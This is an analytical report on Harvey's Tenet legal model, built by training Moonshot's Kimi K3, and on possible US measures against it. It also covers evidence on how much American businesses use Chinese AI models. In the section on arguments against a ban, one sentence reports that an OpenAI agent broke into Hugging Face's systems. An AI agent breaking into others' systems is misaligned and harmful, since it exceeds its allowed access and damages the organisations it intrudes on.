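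No similar letter to Harvey appears to be public, and the committees did not include Harvey among the companies they asked for documents. They may have written to Harvey privately, and they describe their three cases as "illustrative, not exhaustive". Harvey also announced Tenet late in the investigation, 18 days after the committees sent DoorDash the letter described in IANS's *American company faces China AI scrutiny* (2026).

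Harvey could easily have received a letter like the one sent to DoorDash. That letter cited a post on X in which DoorDash co-founder Andy Fang discussed the company's use of AI, according to Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026). Harvey published a much more detailed account than that of what it did with K3.

Harvey might also find it harder than Airbnb did to answer the committees' question about commercial agreements with Chinese developers. Airbnb and DoorDash could say they had none, but K3's licence may require Harvey or Fireworks AI to have one. The committees treat such licences as the start of a "monetization phase", in which Chinese developers begin charging companies that have come to depend on their models.

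### What each measure would do to Tenet

American companies need a licence to export controlled technology to a company on the Commerce Department's **Entity List**, but the list does not forbid them to download or use what that company has published. Harvey has already trained two models on the GLM-5.2 weights from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, which is on the list. If Moonshot were added, Tenet could keep running, but Fireworks would have to be more careful about giving Moonshot technical help, such as unpublished software for running K3 faster. Some law firms might also refuse a product based on a listed company's model, even if using it were legal.

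The order against DeepSeek is the best guide to what a ban on Moonshot would cover. The Department of Homeland Security dated it 24 July and published it on 20 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Federal civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have, though they can request exceptions. The order does not apply to national security systems, private businesses or individuals, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

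The DeepSeek order extends to outside products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Similar wording for Moonshot would almost certainly cover Tenet, because Harvey made Tenet by training K3. Running it on American servers would make no difference. Harvey's direct losses would probably be small, since it sells mostly to law firms and companies. But law firms that work for federal agencies could be affected, because federal contracts can extend such orders to the tools a contractor uses on the job. Harvey would then need to guarantee that it sent none of that work to Tenet, which its routing system should allow.

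On 19 October the US sanctioned five Chinese companies linked to a former Google engineer accused of stealing trade secrets, as reported in ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The case did not involve distillation, but it shows how the government could act if it treated distillation as trade-secret theft. The terms for one of the five, reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026), freeze its property and prohibit all transactions with it except imports of goods.

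Similar sanctions on Moonshot would stop Harvey and Fireworks from paying it or signing a new agreement with it. If K3's licence requires an agreement for a planned service, such as custom models for law firms, Harvey could not lawfully offer that service on K3 without a government exemption from the sanctions. Sanctions would less clearly prohibit Harvey from using weights it had already downloaded free of charge, but it would still need legal advice because its right to use them comes from a continuing licence from Moonshot.

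One proposal could make companies that run Chinese models in the United States liable for harm connected with them. This would threaten Tenet more than a listing would, because few companies can run a model of this size. Fireworks might charge more to cover the risk or drop K3. Harvey could rent 64 B300 chips itself for about $8.4 million a year at Fireworks's current price, roughly 2% of Harvey's recurring revenue, but it would then carry the liability as the host.

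**A general ban** is the only measure on the list that could directly end private law firms' use of Tenet. Its effect would depend largely on whether it covered existing copies. When the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its security software in 2024, customers could keep using what they had without penalty, but Kaspersky could no longer update it. The weights on Fireworks's servers would remain usable under a similar ban, but not under a ban on providing services based on Chinese models, because lawyers use Tenet through a service.

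Even in the worst case, Harvey would lose a model but stay in business. It still buys models from OpenAI and others, and it could train a replacement over two months for about $2.6 million in chips, based on the estimated cost of the first run. By comparison, DoorDash told the committees it might need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system. But a ban on all Chinese weights would be much more disruptive than a ban on Moonshot's alone, because Harvey would have to replace its diligence, table and firm-knowledge models at the same time.

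### Later versions of Kimi

Moonshot has kept releasing models under this pressure, and published K3.1 Pro's weights shortly before the rule on remote computing took effect. That model is K3 with further training, so it probably needed far less computing than a new base model would. Some reports suggest that Moonshot's next model is late. If so, a chip shortage is a plausible cause, but the November rule can't explain a delay that began before it.

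Beijing may also limit what Harvey can get. On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through a developer's online service. That exception doesn't help Harvey, which needs weights it can train and run on American servers and could hardly send confidential client documents to Moonshot. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights after the proposal, so it has not yet stopped such releases.

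Harvey can keep using and retraining its copy of K3, but without later versions it would find it harder to keep up with newer general models.

### The arguments over restrictions

The chairmen of the two committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare Chinese AI models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen think a model could be harder to remove, because a company can download it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. They also argue that developers who answer to Beijing shape how a model behaves, and that Chinese companies are using copied American capabilities and state support to undercut American developers.

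Tenet partly fits that description, since it is a renamed Chinese model and Harvey's first announcement didn't mention K3. But Harvey named K3 two days later, and a single company that knows which model it is running can replace it fairly quickly. The Huawei comparison is more convincing for products whose buyers don't know they contain a Chinese model. It is weaker on data, because network equipment carries live traffic, while downloaded weights have no connection to their maker.

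The committees also put much of the blame on American developers for not offering an open-weight model at the price and performance that businesses want. Their first recommendation is to build one, and their second is to help companies know which models they are running. In Vals AI's legal tests, Meta's Muse Spark Open completed almost twice as many tasks as K3 but cost more than three times as much per task, which supports the committees on price but not on performance.

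Opponents of a ban reply that it would punish Americans without reducing the risk. *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* argues that developers elsewhere would keep using the models, so American researchers would fall behind while attackers kept their access. A ban could also damage talks with Beijing on AI safety. The commentary notes that Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to defend itself when an OpenAI agent broke into its systems in July. This is a good argument against banning the models to stop hackers, but it doesn't address the committees' concern about dependence.

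China's commerce ministry calls the federal order against DeepSeek discriminatory and accuses the US of defining national security too broadly in order to suppress Chinese companies. It attributes the companies' progress to long-term research and investment, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Chinese experts quoted by Global Times say that pressure on companies such as DoorDash will raise costs for American businesses and consumers. Xinhua and Global Times are state media with an interest in the outcome, but the committees also found that low cost was a main reason for using Chinese models.

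### The next Congress

Garbarino and Moolenaar are Republicans and will lose their chairmanships in January 2027, when the Democrats take control of both houses. The new House would also have to renew the select committee. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Morrison Foerster cites predictions that Congress will closely examine how the administration has handled the diversion of chips to China. That would probably direct more attention to the Commerce Department and Nvidia, and possibly less to companies that download Chinese models.

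Democrats could continue the investigation of users, and concern about Chinese technology is common in both parties. Any law would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The administration can act much faster alone, as it did with the DeepSeek order and the rule on remote computing, and it can add Moonshot to the Entity List or a procurement ban without Congress.

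## Whether Harvey's choice shows wider US adoption

On 23 August 2026, three days after Harvey explained how it had trained Tenet, Global Times presented the model as a sign that Chinese AI was spreading among American businesses. The People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's official newspaper, publishes Global Times, so the paper has an interest in reporting that American companies want Chinese technology regardless of the US government's views. The claim is largely right about the direction, since Chinese models did gain American users in 2026, but the size of the gain depends heavily on whether one counts downloads, text processed, money or companies.

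### What the article's experts argued

Chen reports Harvey's results and cites Airbnb's use of Alibaba's Qwen as another case, along with figures from Hugging Face. The headline cites an expert's view that a "customization edge could outweigh geopolitical concerns". The expert is Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime.

Tian's quoted remarks are mainly about how many sizes of model are available. Chinese developers publish models of nearly every size, from Qwen3-4B (4 billion parameters) to K3 (2.8 trillion). He said American open-weight models offer far fewer options outside the middle of that size range. A company can therefore find a Chinese model that fits its computing budget and adapt it, which Tian considered a bigger advantage than any one model's benchmark score. He also said that buyers tend to put performance, cost and business needs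 ahead of "geopolitical rhetoric", which is close to the headline. But he added that the tension was unlikely to disappear and that "US firms are already bearing the cost". So he thought companies would adopt Chinese models and face political consequences for it, which the headline leaves out.

Tenet alone does not illustrate Tian's argument well, because Harvey needed only one very large model for it. Harvey's other August models fit the argument better, since they include one as small as a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model.

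Chen also quotes a post on X by Simon Hedlin, an AI policy researcher, who called Harvey's move a great example of what open weights allow. He argued that developers can train a model on data from one industry, or even one company, and get more accurate answers at lower cost. He thought it unfortunate that America was lagging in such models, but an American model of the same quality would support his argument equally well. So far, Tenet is an example only of training on industry data, because Harvey used legal data but not any customer's data.

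The South China Morning Post had covered Hedlin's post two days earlier, and 观察者网 and IT之家's *OpenAI投资的美国AI公司转用中国开源模型* (2026) relayed its story in Chinese. The newspaper also reported that the telecom company AT&T was using open models heavily but no Chinese ones. Chen's article does not mention AT&T.

### Which companies use Chinese models, and how

News reports often list American "adopters" of Chinese AI together, although the companies do quite different things with it.

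| Company | Chinese model | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Kimi K2.5 | Builds its own coding model on the weights |
| Thomson Reuters | Qwen | Builds its own professional model on the weights |
| Airbnb | Qwen | Runs it in customer support |
| DoorDash | Kimi K2.6 | Gives it simpler work |
| Coinbase | GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.7 | Makes them the default for engineers |
| Lindy | DeepSeek V4 | Makes it the default model |
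| Snowflake | DeepSeek and Z.ai models | Offers them to its customers |
| Thinking Machines | Kimi K2.5 | Used its output as early training data |
| AT&T | None | Studies the risks and uses American open models |

Cursor, another well-known San Francisco company, is the closest parallel to Harvey and built on a Kimi model five months earlier. It released Composer 2, which is based on Kimi K2.5, in March 2026, according to 凤凰网's *美国AI风投报告，前三名全是中国模型* (2026). Like Harvey, Cursor used Fireworks AI during reinforcement learning.

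Thomson Reuters is the best supporting case from the legal industry. Nolan (2026) reports in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* that Thomson Reuters' Qwen-based model would take over document review that had run on Anthropic's Claude. That is a clearer replacement of an American model than the Tenet preview.

Most of the others use Chinese models because they are cheap enough for routine work. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reports that DoorDash's Andy Fang wrote in July that the company delegates "lower-level work" to Kimi. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company preferred Qwen in certain situations because it was "fast and cheap". Airbnb also reported that its customer service agent had cut the average time to resolve a problem from nearly three hours to six seconds, but Qwen is only one part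 of that system, so the result can't be credited to Qwen alone.

Switching to Chinese models can save companies a lot of money. Lindy, a startup with 25 employees, was spending more on AI than on salaries before it switched its default model from Claude to DeepSeek V4 in June, according to 凤凰网's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026). Lindy says its costs fell by about 95%, with the same success rate and slightly slower responses. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase moved routine jobs such as code review and document summaries to Chinese models and nearly halved its AI spending while its token use kept growing.

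Snowflake hosts the Chinese models itself, adds its own safeguards, and lets customers have tasks routed automatically to those models when they are the cheapest or best option. This makes the models available, but Semafor gives no figure for how many customers use them. Semafor also quotes a vice president of the sports merchandiser Fanatics as saying that businesses need a position on Chinese models beyond a blanket refusal. The comment shows interest, but not that Fanatics had adopted a Chinese model.

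Thinking Machines, an American AI lab, is a weak example of adoption. According to Gordon, it used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for Inkling, its own open-weight model. That data may have made Inkling's behavior more like Kimi's in some ways, but Thinking Machines did not build Inkling on Kimi's weights.

Many companies were still just testing open-weight models. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) describes SmartBear, a software company whose head of AI was working out where such models would save money. Scott Likens, global chief AI engineer at the consulting firm PwC, told Kulp that clients constantly asked about open-weight models but that he did not yet see them used at scale.

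Of the companies in the table, only Cursor and Thomson Reuters clearly trained a flagship product from Chinese weights, as Harvey did. Customization explains those cases well, but price is the simpler explanation for the rest.

### AT&T's American alternative

AT&T wanted the same things as these companies and got them without Chinese models. Open models made up 20% of its AI use by May and 40% by early September, Tan (2026) reports in *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI*. AT&T customises Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models to transcribe calls and help with customer service. In Fierce Network's *Open models are driving AT&T’s AI ‘tokenomics’ strategy*, Mark Austin, a vice president in AT&T's data office, named Nvidia's Nemotron as another and said the company looked at every model but had "mostly focused on the American".

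AT&T's daily use grew from about 8 billion tokens last year to more than 45 billion, while its costs stayed roughly flat. Each token therefore cost about 82% less (1 − 8 ÷ 45), close to the saving of up to 80% that AT&T's chief data officer described to Tan. Open models explain only part of this saving, because AT&T also built a router that sends easy questions to cheaper models. The router cut the cost of coding and some other advanced tasks by up to 56%, with a 2% loss in quality, according to PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source*.

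American models were good enough because of how Austin chose the tasks. He estimates that open models are six to ten months behind the best closed ones, so today's open models should handle any task that AT&T set up with a closed model more than a year ago, perhaps after some changes to the instructions. Such tasks account for about a quarter of AT&T's tokens.

Harvey could not use that method for Tenet. In August even the best closed models failed most tasks on LAB, so a model that only matched last year's best would have been of little use. AT&T also has more reason than most companies to avoid Chinese suppliers, because Congress had to pay to remove Huawei equipment from its industry. In August it was still evaluating the risks of DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models and had not ruled them out.

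### Downloads and copies

Chinese open models passed American ones in total downloads by August 2025 and led by more than 400 million by March 2026, according to *The ATOM Report* (2026). The count is global, so it doesn't measure American adoption. It is also a poor measure of use by companies, because Fireworks can download K3 once and serve thousands of customers with it, while a hobbyist's automated test might download a tiny model every hour.

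The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarizes a report Hugging Face published on 14 August, shows that the most downloaded models can differ greatly from the most discussed ones. No model released in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded, and 13 of those 25 dated from 2022. Models with fewer than 1 billion parameters accounted for 83% of all-time downloads, and those above 100 billion for 1%. A lead in total downloads is therefore mostly a lead in small models and provides very little evidence about K3.

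Hugging Face also counts derivatives, the modified versions of models that people upload, which are closer to what Harvey made. Qwen had 151,448 derivatives and Google's models had 82,506, according to the report as quoted by Constellation Research. But many derivatives involve no training. About 28,500 of Qwen's are conversions to a file format for running models on ordinary computers. The count also excludes Tenet because Harvey keeps its weights private, as most companies that train a model for their own product would.

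### Tokens, money and companies

OpenRouter is a marketplace where customers can switch between hundreds of models. In July, Chinese models processed about 60% of the tokens that US companies used there, up from less than 10% a year earlier, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). Tan gives a similar figure of 58% for August, but it covers open models from any country and all US users, not just companies.

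OpenRouter attracts customers who are looking for alternatives. A company that uses only Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic, in which case its tokens don't appear in OpenRouter's figures. Agents, which take in large amounts of repeated input, account for 80% of OpenRouter's tokens. One inexpensive model can also make up a large share of the total. In the week of 2 to 8 November, Chinese models processed 116 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens on OpenRouter worldwide, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash alone processed 53 trillion, according to 凤凰网.

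The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures makes a broader estimate, that Chinese models receive 89% of what American companies spend on open models. It had the polling company Morning Consult survey 400 American business decision-makers in September. Kimi receives 61% of the spending, ahead of DeepSeek with 15%, Z.ai's GLM with 11% and Meta's Llama with 7%, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026). Kimi can lead in spending while DeepSeek leads in tokens because Kimi costs far more. In July, K3's output price was about 17 times that of DeepSeek V4.

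The 89% figure sounds like a Chinese victory until one looks at how little companies spend on open models. 财联社's *Anthropic投资人：美国企业的开源支出账单近9成流向中国公司* (2026) reports that open models process 19% of tokens but receive only 4% of model spending. Menlo's average prices, $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones, explain the difference:

0.19 × 0.13 ÷ (0.19 × 0.13 + 0.81 × 0.70) ≈ 0.04.

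Chinese models therefore receive about 3.6% of American companies' model spending (89% of 4%), and Kimi about 2.4%. Despite 财联社's headline, much of this money probably doesn't reach China, because companies often pay American hosts to run the weights. Airbnb, for example, told Congress it had paid no Chinese developer.

Menlo also counts about 2,900 trillion open-model tokens a month, which implies roughly 15,000 trillion for all models. OpenRouter processes about 900 trillion a month, or about 6% of that total, if Menlo and OpenRouter count the same kinds of use.

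Menlo's estimates also have weaknesses. The shares for individual open models probably rest on a much smaller group than the full 400, since many companies don't pay for open models. Spending figures can also miss models that companies run on their own chips. And Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, which sells closed models and benefits if open ones look marginal.

Menlo found that only 10% of AI developers used post-training in 2026, up from 6% in 2025, and that 91% of those developers relied on an outside partner. Harvey used both post-training and an outside partner, so it belongs to a small but growing group. Most companies that use Chinese models don't do the kind of training that Hedlin admired, unless post-training is much more common among them than among developers in general.

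Ramp, which sells corporate cards and spending software, reports the most modest figures because it counts companies. In June, 5.8% of its customers that paid for AI used a model-serving platform, a service that gives access to many open and closed models, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. The share rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* put it at 6.4% in August, or 3.6% of all businesses in the data. Ramp says the share using open models is probably lower, because some customers use these platforms only for closed models.

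The companies in this group are unusually heavy users of AI. They spent a median of $248 per employee on it in June, compared with $10.59 for all companies that paid for AI, and 96.4% of them also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. They seem to be adding cheap models to the ones they already buy, as Harvey did. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, is "relatively bearish" about Chinese models gaining broad use among American businesses.

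Ramp's method misses companies that download Chinese models' weights to their own servers or use the models through another product, such as Snowflake's platform. If a law firm paid Harvey and Harvey used Tenet to answer its questions, Ramp would record a payment for legal software. So Ramp probably undercounts this kind of indirect use, although nobody has measured by how much.

All these measures rose in 2026, so the word "growing" in the Global Times headline is well supported. "Traction" is accurate for cheap, high-volume work and for technology companies with engineers who can switch models. The typical American business that bought AI still bought it from OpenAI or Anthropic. iTiger's *Why AT&T is Betting Big on Open-Weight AI* reports that the research firm Gartner expects open models to support more than half of business uses within two years, up from less than 10% now, but that forecast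 includes American models.

### Whether China offers a wider range

Hugging Face's August report supports Tian's argument as it applies to the largest models. Chen cites its finding that in almost every month of 2026, the largest open model from a Chinese lab was bigger than any from an American one. The biggest Chinese release each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters. American releases mostly stayed under 130 billion, apart from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 561 billion, and Inkling, with 952 billion.

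Tian's claim is much weaker for small models. Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 open models in 2026, more than anyone else, and AT&T built its own telecom models on Gemma. The range Tian describes also comes from Chinese suppliers together more than from any one of them. Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and Xiaomi publish almost nothing below 70 billion parameters, while Alibaba and Tencent cover most sizes. A company that wants K3 for hard jobs and a small model for simple ones has to learn two model families and comply with two licences, much as it would if it paired K3 with an American model.

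Chen reports that some large American releases build on Chinese models or use material from Chinese labs. The AI Wire's summary of the same Hugging Face report makes the stronger claim that most American releases above 100 billion parameters build on Chinese models. A client that objects to any Chinese influence would have to ask how a model was trained as well as who released it.

The choice of American open models improved quickly after Harvey started its work. The newsletter Interconnects ranked Thinking Machines' Inkling the best American open model of the summer, ahead of Nvidia's and Arcee's. On 11 August, The Information reported that Meta would publish the weights of its flagship Muse Spark 1.2, and Meta did so that month. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued at the time that the answer to foreign open models was to make American ones the best in the world.

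By December, the best American open model was still modestly behind the best Chinese one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) used Artificial Analysis scores to estimate that the best Chinese open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI's own index shows an average lag of four months for the best open models since January, so Raschka's figure for Kimi is plausible. The three-month difference between Kimi and Ergo is roughly the time between Moonshot's launches of K3 and K3.1 Pro.

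But general scores can mislead a buyer with a specific task. In Vals AI's November results on LAB, Meta's Muse Spark Open and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small both beat K3 and K3.1 Pro. Muse Spark Open leads K3 by about 2.4 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Inkling 2 Small leads it by about 1.8, so that result is less certain. For legal agents, American open models had caught up with Kimi and probably passed it.

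### Why Harvey chose K3

Harvey needed weights it could train, which ruled out closed models. K3 was the strongest open-weight model in July, six points ahead of the runner-up, GLM-5.2, on Artificial Analysis's general index. Any American open model in that ranking was at least six points behind K3. Meta released the weights of its flagship model in August, too late for Harvey's two-month training run, which ended that month.

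Harvey most likely chose K3 because it was stronger than the alternatives before any customization. K3's open weights let Harvey customize it, but that alone can't explain the choice, because Harvey could also customize American open-weight models and had seen similar gains on Nvidia's Nemotron.

Harvey has not confirmed this. Its August post gives general reasons for using open weights but does not explain why it preferred K3 to Nemotron, Inkling or GLM-5.2. Harvey says it tested several models as graders but mentions no such comparison for the base model. It may also have chosen K3 partly because Fireworks had already trained Kimi K2.6 on LAB tasks in June, or because Fireworks's software supported K3 best.

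The post doesn't mention China or political risk either. Harvey may have considered the risk and found it acceptable, discussed it privately with clients, or given it little thought. Its actions are slightly more informative. The White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's model on 22 July, and Harvey still launched Tenet four weeks later and publicly named K3. But much of the training was probably complete when the accusation came, and Harvey risked little by continuing, because no rule prohibited K3 and it could still send customers' work to other models. A company with large federal contracts and no alternative supplier might have decided differently.

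Harvey has also kept using Chinese models after American ones improved. In its latest diligence work, it trains GLM-5.3, which comes from a company on the US Entity List. This suggests that Harvey is willing to use Chinese models other than K3, although it had already built its diligence system around the GLM family and switching would have meant redoing some work.

The next version of Tenet will be a better test, because Harvey now has a real choice. Meta's Muse Spark Open is stronger than K3 on LAB and cheaper to train. If Harvey picked a later Kimi model anyway, political concerns would appear to have little effect on its decision. A move to Muse Spark Open would be harder to interpret, since Harvey could be choosing it as the strongest base model or because of concerns about Washington.
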